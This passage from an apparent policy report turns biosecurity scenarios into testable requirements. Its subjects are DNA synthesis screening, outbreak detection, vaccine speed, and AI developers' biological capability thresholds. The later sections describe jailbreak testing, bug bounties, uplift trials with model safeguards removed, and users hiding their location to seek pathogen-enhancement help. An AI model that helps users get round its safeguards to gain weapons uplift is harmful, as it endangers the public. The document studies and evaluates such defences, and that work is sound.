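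The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) now has states and large cities choose the threats that matter most to them and set targets by filling in the blanks in standard sentences. In one, a community commits to provide shelter, food and water for a given number of people within a given time of an incident, and to keep doing so for a given period. The community then estimates how much of the target it could meet today. The shared wording lets FEMA compare places and add up their gaps. The weakness is that the same community picks the scenario, sets the target and assesses its own capacity.

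Stockpiles of medicines start from a **material threat assessment**. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the Department of Homeland Security decides which biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents pose a serious enough threat to national security, and estimates how many people a plausible attack would expose. The health department then works out what treatments those people would need. In 2004 it ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, enough to give 25 million people three doses each. The manufacturer, VaxGen, missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, so the department cancelled the contract of about $877 million two years after the order, leaving the country without the new vaccine.

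The size of the purchase depends on how many people are assumed to be exposed. If the assumed attack exposed half as many people, the same reasoning would give 37.5 million doses. The public can't easily check the exposure figure, because the government keeps most details of these assessments secret.

### The attacker that guards must defeat

Nuclear regulators deal with the many possible attacks on a site by setting a **design basis threat**, a standard description of the attackers that the site's security must be able to defeat. The public version of the American rule for power plants describes well-trained attackers who carry automatic weapons and are willing to die. They may also have help from an insider and may use a vehicle bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the plants, keeps the number of attackers and other details secret.

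At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to reach and disable the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. The guards fail if the attackers could have destroyed enough of it to seriously damage the reactor core. This is among the strictest tests of any scenario-based requirement, because a skilled opponent is trying to defeat the guards.

Two disputes show how such a test can go wrong. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, a security company, to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so it was often testing its own staff. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined how the commission had revised its standard opponent after the September 2001 attacks. Commission staff had removed some weapons from the draft after the industry objected to them. The auditors said this made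 it appear that the commission had considered what plants could afford to defend against as well as what attackers might do.

A private company can't reasonably defend itself against an army, so there must be a limit on the attacks it has to prepare for. The American rules leave attacks by enemy states to the government. The same division makes sense in biology, since no DNA supplier can stop a state that makes its own materials.

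### The reasonable worst case and Covid-19

The British government plans for a **reasonable worst case**, the worst plausible form of a risk once highly unlikely forms are excluded. For pandemic influenza, it assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5 per cent of those would die, which is up to about 840,000 deaths in a country of 67 million. In the 2017 National Risk Register, it expected a new infectious disease other than influenza to cause symptoms in several thousand people and kill up to 100. Covid-19, which was such a disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom.

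The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the government for relying on a single scenario for each risk. It also found that planners had prepared to cope with the deaths in the influenza scenario, but had given little thought to preventing them by stopping the spread of a disease through mass testing, contact tracing or isolating the infected. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios and holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years.

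The main problem with the influenza scenario was that it specified the wrong features, not that it was too small, since it had more deaths than Covid-19 caused. A plan built around influenza could assume that a vaccine would follow from existing designs and that antiviral drugs would already be in store, but neither helped against a coronavirus in early 2020.

### Disease X and the 100 Days Mission

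In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its list of priorities for medical research. The name is a planning placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to be dangerous to people. Because the scenario includes so little detail, researchers can't prepare a finished vaccine for it. They have to build things that would work against many diseases, such as vaccine platforms that manufacturers can adapt to a new virus.

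The **100 Days Mission** sets a measurable target: to have safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, proposed it, and the G7 governments backed it in 2021. British regulators authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

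Nobody can run the full test before Disease X appears, but real outbreaks test parts of it. In September 2022, Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus. The first doses of candidate vaccines arrived 79 days later, and the outbreak ended before anyone could use them in a trial. When the disease returned in January 2025, researchers began a vaccine trial four days after the declaration. This was a real improvement in readiness, but the candidates already existed, so it is little evidence of how quickly scientists could design a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus.

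### Threatcasting

**Threatcasting** is a way of finding new threats, whereas the methods so far start from an accepted list. The futurist Brian David Johnson developed it at Intel and later at Arizona State University. Specialists from different fields hear briefings on technology, society and security. In small groups, they then imagine a particular person facing a particular threat about ten years from now, and work backwards to the present. They look for "flags", events outside their control that would show the threat approaching, and "gates", actions they could take to prevent it or limit the damage.

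For KILL-9, a flag might be the first publicly available design tool that works without expert help, and a gate might be a law that makes every DNA supplier verify its customers. An agency can watch for the flag. The gate is the start of a requirement because it specifies a barrier, but it still needs a test and a pass mark.

The published evidence that threatcasting works is thin and comes largely from the people who run the workshops. Their reports show that participants can produce many flags and gates, but not that the flags give useful warning. The nearest experimental support comes from a psychology paper. *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people asked to explain an event gave longer explanations, with more concrete happenings, when they treated the event as certain than when they treated it as merely possible. Whether the event was in the past or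 the future made little difference. Assuming that a disaster has happened may therefore help people think of more ways it could come about, but the experiment didn't measure whether those ways were the likely ones.

A better test would be to write down the flags with dates, have other experts write a list without using the fiction, and later count the hits and false alarms on each list. Threatcasting looks about a decade ahead, and its early workshops took place in the mid-2010s, so some of their flags are now old enough to check.

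### Three requirements from the Munich story

The event tree for the Munich exercise showed several barriers that the writers had assumed would fail. Each can become a requirement, as the table below shows for three of them. The targets for outbreak detection and the first vaccine are real, and the figures marked "example" are invented.

| Part | Customer checks | Outbreak detection | Vaccine speed |
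|---|---|---|---|
| Critical step | KILL-9 poses as a start-up and buys synthetic DNA | The virus spreads before anyone recognises it | The world waits a year for a vaccine |
| Barrier | The supplier checks the order and the customer | Hospitals, laboratories and wastewater monitoring | Vaccine designs and factories prepared in advance |
| Performance claim | Suppliers stop dangerous orders from customers they can't verify | Agencies find and report a new outbreak quickly | Makers can deliver a new vaccine quickly and in bulk |
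| Test | Authorised testers place orders without warning | Review of real outbreaks, and planted samples | Timed rehearsals with a little-known virus |
| Pass mark | 90% of test orders stopped, and under 5% of honest orders delayed by more than two days (example) | 7 days to detect, 1 to notify, 7 to respond | First authorisation in 100 days, then 40 million doses a day (second figure an example) |
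| Owner | The supplier, with an outside tester | The national public health agency | One named body in each country |
| Date of revision | Every year (example) | After each outbreak | Every two years (example) |

### Customer checks by DNA suppliers

DNA suppliers make genetic material to order for laboratories. Screening an order means checking it for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. In the Munich story, the customer check fails without comment.

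*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies began screening orders voluntarily, and the paper describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and government. By 2024 the White House had a framework for federally funded researchers. In its guidance on the framework, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told suppliers to check orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with stricter rules due on 13 October 2026.

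Those stricter rules had a deadline but no usable test. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) explained that suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only those that resemble an entry on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government still had not issued its promised guidance on how to apply the standard.

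On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a new national policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must then buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised.

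The policy also adds several steps that had been missing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and run adversarial tests on suppliers and their screening systems. Previously, suppliers vouched for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose up to five years of federal funding, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. But NIST has yet to write the standards that determine the pass mark, and the policy requires NIST to do its work only if funds are available.

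The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so it would not bind a start-up with no federal grant, like KILL-9's cover company. Many suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, since running one system is simpler, but the policy does not require it. NTI wants Congress to extend the checks to every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senator Tom Cotton that would require audits and adversarial testing. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

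Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work in this area, has published targets for the whole industry in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic adversarial tests. It also wants legitimate customers to get DNA cheaply and easily, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers are weak.

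These are better than most targets in biosecurity, but they need tightening. If the 90 per cent refers to all suppliers, the 80 per cent is redundant, because a company that doesn't screen can't pass. If it refers only to suppliers that screen, as few as 72 per cent of all suppliers might pass. The targets for legitimate customers have no numbers, so a supplier could do well on the security test by turning away honest scientists. Someone refused by one company may also approach another, so the percentage of suppliers that pass doesn't measure the percentage of attacks prevented, and reporting refused orders matters as much as refusing them.

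The number of test orders matters too. A supplier that stops only 80 per cent of dangerous orders still has an 11 per cent chance of stopping ten out of ten. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 90 per cent, a supplier would have to stop 29 test orders in a row:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, which is below 0.05

A company would need to pass 299 test orders in a row to show a pass rate above 99 per cent. A tester who can afford only ten orders a year for each company can identify the worst suppliers but can't certify the best ones.

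The review schedule may be the weakest part of the new policy, which calls for a review at least every four years. NTI wants binding rules that are reviewed every two years. Monrad and colleagues report that technical advances, including more capable AI agents, made them change their strategy within six months. They also accept that screening may one day protect less than they had hoped. A fixed schedule is too slow for a field that changes this quickly, unless the requirement's owner must also revise it whenever a test reveals a new weakness.

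### Outbreak detection

Between the first two briefings of the Munich exercise, the number of cases doubles about every ten days. If it had grown at the same rate beforehand, discovery 30 days before the first briefing would have come at about 7,000 cases instead of about 55,000. At that rate, each week of delay increases the number of cases by about 60 per cent.

Early detection would be hard with this virus. In the model that Severance and colleagues used, nine in ten infected people have mild symptoms or none, but can spread the virus for ten days. Doctors would probably notice the first cluster of paralysed patients, but many other people would be infected by then. Monitoring that doesn't depend on patients seeking care, such as testing wastewater, could give earlier warning. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls current outbreak detection too reactive and recommends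 wastewater monitoring, air sampling and wider genetic sequencing. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also recommends investing in surveillance that uses AI.

To turn such proposals into a requirement, a government can use an existing standard known as 7-1-7, which public health specialists proposed in 2021. Under it, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authorities within one day, and complete the first response measures within another seven. When researchers applied the standard to 41 past outbreaks in five countries, about a quarter met all three targets. Separate targets show which stage is slow, so a country that detects outbreaks quickly but takes three weeks to respond can work on its response instead of adding laboratories.

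Real outbreaks often test this system, but they seldom involve an engineered virus. Officials could add tests with planted samples, for instance by sending harmless genetic material to a wastewater laboratory without warning and timing its report. They would also need to limit false alarms, because a laboratory that reported an unknown threat every week would easily meet the seven-day target, but the health ministry would eventually ignore its reports.

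### Vaccine speed

In the story, WHO declares a pandemic emergency around the time of the second briefing, on 12 August 2026. Vaccination begins a year later, after 857 million cases. If cases had grown by a constant percentage each day between those dates, the total 100 days after the declaration would have been about 3 million. This rough estimate shows why CEPI measures success in days.

A date alone is not enough, though. The story's model assumes 4 million vaccinations a day worldwide, each a single dose that protects completely. Once masks and distancing have reduced transmission to 1.44 new infections per case, about 31 per cent of the population must be immune before the outbreak shrinks:

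1 − 1/1.44 ≈ 0.31

That is about 2.4 billion people in a world of 7.9 billion. Vaccinating them would take 600 days at 4 million a day, or 60 days at 40 million a day. At the slower rate, even a vaccine that arrived on day 100 would leave most of the world unprotected for more than a year.

Severance and colleagues describe 4 million vaccinations a day as close to the peak rate during the Covid-19 pandemic. That is roughly the American peak, whereas the worldwide peak in 2021 was about 40 million, according to Our World in Data. The error doesn't affect the story's death toll, because the story ends as vaccination begins. But an official who copied the figure into a requirement would be aiming for a tenth of what the world has already achieved.

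### RAND's layered strategy

These three requirements cover only part of the route from a group's intentions to a pandemic. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) proposes nine kinds of safeguard that reinforce one another.

| Function | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive AI systems |
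| Restrict access to materials | One: wider screening of biological products and the people who buy them |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, tracing attacks to their source, and rapid outbreak response |
| Detect misuse | Two: monitoring how people use AI models, and sharing warning signs |

Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that the RAND team assessed what different types of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, and how each safeguard would hinder them. Someone with little money may give up if a supplier refuses an order. A state can get round such barriers, so defenders have to persuade it that an attack would fail or be traced back to it. This is why the strategy treats vaccines and outbreak response as deterrents.

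RAND also emphasises combining signals. A strange question to a chatbot and a refused order for DNA could together be a warning, even if neither means anything alone. No single company sees both, so the strategy needs a shared reporting system, which raises privacy and legal questions that will take time to settle. Some evidence suggests that monitoring finds suspicious behaviour. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid which country they were in while seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many cases the company missed, but it could be measured with planted test cases.

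In RAND's podcast about the strategy (2026), the host describes its worst cases as at least ten times the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic. Steph Guerra, the lead author, puts confirmed Covid-19 deaths at about 7 million, so the threshold would be about 70 million deaths. The Munich story, with 60 million, falls just short of it. Guerra argues that such events are not hard to imagine, since the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. The 1918 pandemic shows how much harm a natural disease can do, but it is weak evidence about whether attackers could cause as much.

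Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that the safeguards could also slow science, because some of the tools and data RAND wants to protect are helping researchers find new medicines. Guerra proposes tiered access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive data. Tiered access would work best for data that nobody has yet produced, which the participants in Munich hardly discussed.

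Early warning, monitoring and rapid response are still broad functions. Each needs a standard to meet and someone responsible for meeting it before anyone can tell whether it works. RAND warns that several would be much less effective if the United States acted alone. A defence that depends on another country's laboratory needs someone in that country who is responsible for it.

### Checking requirements against other scenarios

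Planning for one scenario can leave a country well prepared for that scenario and little else. Britain's influenza plans are a damaging example. The mistake resembles overfitting in statistics, where a model follows the details of past data so closely that it predicts new data badly. A ministry that took the Munich story too literally might buy ventilators for a paralysing virus and then face one that attacks the kidneys.

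Planners can test a requirement that came from one scenario against other scenarios. They can keep the threshold fixed, change the scenario and check whether meeting the requirement would still help.

| Scenario | Customer checks | Detection within 7 days | Vaccine within 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist group posing as a start-up | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| State programme that makes its own materials | No effect | Helps | Helps |
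| Escape from a laboratory | Little effect | Helps | Helps |
| Natural pandemic | No effect | Helps | Helps |
| Anthrax released over a city | Depends on how the attackers got it | Too slow for many victims | Too slow |

Detection and vaccines are useful in four of the five cases, which makes them easier to justify to someone who finds KILL-9 far-fetched. Customer checks help in fewer cases, but of the three measures, only they could prevent an attack rather than limit it, and they may be cheap enough to be worth having for that purpose alone. Anthrax, in the last row, can kill within days, so a country that met the detection and vaccine targets would still need the 48-hour target for antibiotics. Robust decision making is a formal version of this exercise that uses computers to test plans against very large numbers of possible futures.

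Adding scenarios helps only if they differ in features that the defences rely on. Before 2020, the British government had two disease scenarios, one for a huge influenza pandemic and one for a small outbreak of a new disease, and Covid-19 fell between them. Ten more influenza scenarios would not have helped. Planners would have learned more by taking one scenario and changing features such as whether drugs already existed, whether people could spread the disease before they felt ill, and whether contact tracers could keep up.

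## How does a scenario become a safety threshold for an AI model?

AI companies also write defensive requirements, but for their own products. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Most of their biological thresholds begin with the same short scenario, in which a person with basic technical training, such as a science degree, asks an AI model for help making a known biological weapon.

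To use this scenario, a company has to word it as a threshold, test whether a model reaches it, choose safeguards to match, and decide whether to release the model. The scenario doesn't specify how skilled the person is, what they could have done without the model, or how much harm they might cause, and companies have filled in these details differently.

### The thresholds in words

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table follows that comparison, except that Anthropic's wording comes from the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). "CB" stands for chemical and biological.

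| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
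| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Give uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replace the rare expertise needed to develop new weapons | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help | Not stated |

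Anterola and colleagues match the first three thresholds to the scenario of a novice with a known pathogen, though they warn that the companies agree only on vague phrases. Even those phrases don't quite match, because Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources and OpenAI by their skill. A trained biologist with little money would fit Google DeepMind's description but not OpenAI's. Google DeepMind also has no higher threshold equivalent to CB-2 and Critical.

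*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies for judging a new model against existing AI models rather than against people working without AI. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth compared with the one before. No single release looks alarming, but after five of them the chance is about 2.5 times what it was. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem, but a control group recruited today can't reproduce 2021 conditions, partly because ordinary search engines now give answers written by AI.

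Anthropic has already had to rewrite its higher threshold, CB-2. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons with effects far worse than Covid-19. In April, in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that "many models already" gave significant help if those words were read literally, but said this reading didn't match the danger it had in mind. The new version covers models that could stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and applies to weapons with effects comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of changes that it wanted the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold is now harder to reach in that a model must be able to replace an expert rather than only help one, but easier in that the disaster no longer has to be far worse than Covid-19.

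### What each kind of test can show

Knowledge benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best models score about 52 per cent on a test of practical virology, while experts average about 22 per cent. Such a score shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not that a novice could follow its advice in a laboratory. A low score can be more informative, because a model that doesn't know the basics can't teach them. But models improve quickly, and a test stops being useful once they all do well. OpenAI has acknowledged that this happened to its long written questions about biological threats.

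In **expert red-teaming**, specialists question a model at length and judge how much it would help an attacker. They can spot a bad plan that sounds convincing, which a multiple-choice test would miss. They can also prove that a model can give dangerous help by finding one example, but they can't show how often a novice would get that help or whether the novice could have found it elsewhere.

A **controlled uplift trial** addresses the second problem by adding a comparison group. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of steps. In July 2025 the institute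 listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it examined. Such trials come closest to the scenario but, like OpenAI's earlier study, test only written plans.

These tests measure what a model can do, so companies usually run them with the safeguards off. **Safeguard testing** checks whether somebody could get the same help from the product on sale. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. Companies also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks through "bug bounties". In its plans for much more capable models, Anthropic aims for its own testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programme combined. This is a proper defensive requirement because the company could fail to meet it. However, testing can't prove that no jailbreak exists, because testers may have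 missed one.

### The decisions of 2026

Companies usually publish a **system card** when they release a model, describing the model's abilities and the tests that informed the decision to release it. The 2026 cards show that Anthropic handles uncertainty differently at its two thresholds.

When Anthropic is unsure whether a model has reached CB-1, it errs on the side of caution. It first treated a model as having reached this threshold in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, and called the decision provisional. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, that it is hard to be fully confident whether *any* model passes the threshold. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the stronger safeguards because it was broadly more capable than models that already had them. Anthropic therefore treats a model as CB-1 when it cannot rule out that the model would significantly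 help a novice, even if no one has seen a novice succeed.

OpenAI has reasoned in the same way. It said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached the High level, but applied the safeguards for that level anyway, and it did the same for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. An outsider can't tell from these decisions which company's model was the most dangerous, because the companies worded their thresholds differently and used different tests.

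At CB-2, Anthropic has so far decided that each model falls short, even when it was unsure.

| Claude model | Released in 2026 | Reason for deciding that it had not reached CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | No single plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed |
| Mythos 5 | June | A "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Experts found weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and misplaced confidence |
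| Opus 5.5 | September | The same weaknesses remained, and users without expertise missed its scientific errors |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | On the whole, less capable than models that had not reached CB-2 |

The June decision was the most difficult. In that month's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is close to the CB-2 wording that the company had replaced weeks earlier. A critic could say that Anthropic moved the threshold just before a model reached it, but the company had said in April that it would probably change the wording, and older models had already met the old version if it was read literally.

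By September the decision rested mainly on expert opinion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources on an automated biology task, so the model's score may understate its ability. They are most concerned that Anthropic reported no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders early access to test other risks.

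The decision about Haiku 5.5 was based on even less direct evidence. Anthropic ran only automated tests and relied on the model being weaker overall than others that had not reached CB-2. That is a reasonable way to save experts' time, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger on some tasks. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of some genetic sequences, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new ones.

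A company can also release a model with some of its abilities restricted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for September describes one model sold in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for approved users. Opus 5.5 also has broader biology safeguards than CB-1 calls for, even though Anthropic decided it had not reached CB-2. If a model does reach CB-2, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most likely threats. It has therefore already done part of what the higher threshold would require, so wrongly deciding that a model falls below CB-2 would matter less than it might seem. Separately, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger protection against well-funded thieves at that level, but says it can't promise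 to follow those recommendations alone.

### Building a safety case

At CB-1, Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy doesn't list the tests a model must pass. The argument must cover people who use the product and people who steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. That conclusion is the main claim of a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

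The threat model structures the argument, because each way the person in the scenario could get help needs its own claim and evidence. A simple, invented case might look like this.

| How the person gets help | Developer's claim | Evidence | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the public product | Filters block dangerous answers | Tests with a large set of harmful requests | Too many answers get through |
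| Uses a jailbreak | Jailbreaks are hard to find and soon stop working | Bug bounties and monitoring records | One keeps working for weeks |
| Poses as an approved scientist | Identity checks catch impostors | Unannounced attempts by testers | A tester gets an account |
| Steals the weights | Thieves can't copy the model | Mock break-ins | A tester copies it |

The last column keeps a safety case from becoming a list of reassuring facts. But the case, like any list of scenarios, can leave something out, such as a dishonest employee.

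Touzet and colleagues think safety cases are useful but can't replace risk models. A safety case isn't meant to cover every scenario or estimate how much harm remains. For example, a developer might show that its filters stop 99 per cent of harmful requests. Whether that is good enough depends on how many people make such requests and how often, and a risk model includes those quantities. Touzet and colleagues suggest one arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and a regulator compares the results with a level of risk set in advance.

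A company could also satisfy Anthropic's recommended claim without making anyone safer. If a rival has already released an equally capable model that anyone can download, another release may not make an attacker "significantly more likely" to succeed, because the attacker can already get the same help. Each company could make this argument about the others. Measuring risk against a fixed baseline would prevent this, but it would also hold a company responsible for danger that its own product did not add.

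### Are the words too vague?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that developers have made similar promises but test them with methods that can't be compared. Its criticisms include small samples and missing control groups. Two companies could test the same model, reach opposite decisions and both claim to have kept their promises. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds that companies often don't specify which kind of user they are assessing. Testing a model with novices provides little evidence of what an expert could do with it.

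Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights have tried to replace the vague words with criteria. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sets out before a trial begins who may take part, what the plans must cover, and how to decide whether the model helped. For biology, participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but must not have finished a degree in the subject. The attack in each scenario must be intended to cause 100 or more casualties. Specialists then score the plans without knowing which participants had access to the model.

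Participants fall into three groups. The first plans without the model on the first day and revises its plans with the model on the second, the second group never uses the model, and the third has it from the start. Comparing the groups separates help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one, because a person who already has a plan may need quite different help. The team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although some plans written with the model earned expert-level ratings for their instructions in the other fields too. A threshold based on the quality of instructions would therefore have led to a different result from one based on uplift.

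Gupta and colleagues still leave room for judgement, because they require an effect to be statistically significant and "of meaningful magnitude", and "meaningful" is one of the words they set out to define. Their participants also differ from the people in Anthropic's scenario, since a biology graduate has the basic technical background that Anthropic describes but would be too qualified for this trial.

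Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail, far in advance, which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold. It admits that this flexibility has a drawback, since one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. But the company has reason to be wary of fixed rules. It once set a twofold improvement as a warning level in its uplift trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. With such small groups, the difference between 1.97 and 2 could easily be due to chance, so a strict rule would have made an important decision depend on noise.

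These are good reasons not to set the tests years ahead, but a company could still set them for its next model. Before testing begins, it could publish the number of participants, the comparison group and the result that would count as reaching the threshold. Outsiders could then check whether the company had followed its own rule, which they can't do if it explains the decision only afterwards. The company could choose differently for the model after that.

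### Capability and risk

Even a precisely defined capability is only one input to a risk model. Companies base thresholds on capability partly because they can test it before release, whereas they have little information about how many people want to start an epidemic. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which go beyond the capability tests in its system cards and are supposed to explain how its models' abilities, the threat models and the safeguards combine. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions expected harm, but that only helps if someone can estimate the harm.

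Anterola and colleagues tried to find a common minimum threshold on this basis. They adjust the estimated harm for the way a company releases its model:

harm under a given form of release = exposure factor × harm if the public can use the model online

The exposure factor is 1 for public online access. It is lower if only approved users can reach the model, and it can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model, because people can then remove the safeguards. If a model would cause 40 expected deaths a year with public online access, checks on users that cut the factor to 0.05 would reduce the figure to 2. The same capability can therefore be acceptable in one form of release and not in another, but nobody has measured these factors well. The team chose its own values for cyberattacks and calls for audits to replace them.

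For biological weapons, the team concluded that it couldn't yet set a common threshold. It wanted a test that models have not already mastered, that several organisations accept, and that covers the whole route to an attack, but no existing test meets all three conditions. For a future threshold, the team proposes a simulation that combines experts' estimates of the model's help at each stage, as in Murray and colleagues' method. A model would reach the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset level, such as a doubling of the chance of success. The rule is cautious because, at that level, a model would need only about a one-in-ten chance of doubling an attacker's chance of success to reach the threshold.

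The help would also have to come at the stages that depend on materials and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues reason that better information does little for someone who still can't do the laboratory work. That is right if information was never the obstacle. But as the Munich event tree showed, help at one difficult stage can multiply the risk even if the other stages stay just as hard. Before ignoring help with information, analysts would need to show that novices could already find and understand that information without AI.

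The team's cyber example shows why a common threshold would be useful. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in six. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not trigger a similar response for Mythos Preview, the stronger model.

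### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. As Jackson and colleagues explain, Measure 3.3 of the code calls for systemic risk modelling, and the code also calls for risk estimation. A capability score alone therefore seems insufficient. But the code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and specialists disagree about which methods qualify. A developer might submit a detailed event tree or a few pages of narrative, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting either.

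California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the method. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Anterola and colleagues summarise both laws' definition of catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

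California's legal definition of catastrophic risk covers much smaller disasters than the companies' thresholds do. An attack that killed 60 people would qualify, while CB-2 concerns events on the scale of Covid-19, so a model that hasn't reached CB-2 could still pose a catastrophic risk under Californian law. Anthropic says it deals with such legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

A court can apply the figure of fifty people, but "materially contributing" raises the same difficulty as "significantly help". The laws rely heavily on what companies choose to write in their frameworks. If a developer promises to run a particular trial before each release and skips it, officials can show that it broke its promise. But to show that it broke a promise to guard against "significant" help, they first have to prove what "significant" meant.

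## How have scenario assumptions fared when tested?

Company thresholds and the laws that rely on them are based on the assumption that an AI model could help a person with little training make a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that whole scenario, but researchers have tested parts of it with harmless materials. Novices gained far less from AI in the laboratory than many specialists had expected, while AI matched experts on written tests years sooner than many had expected.

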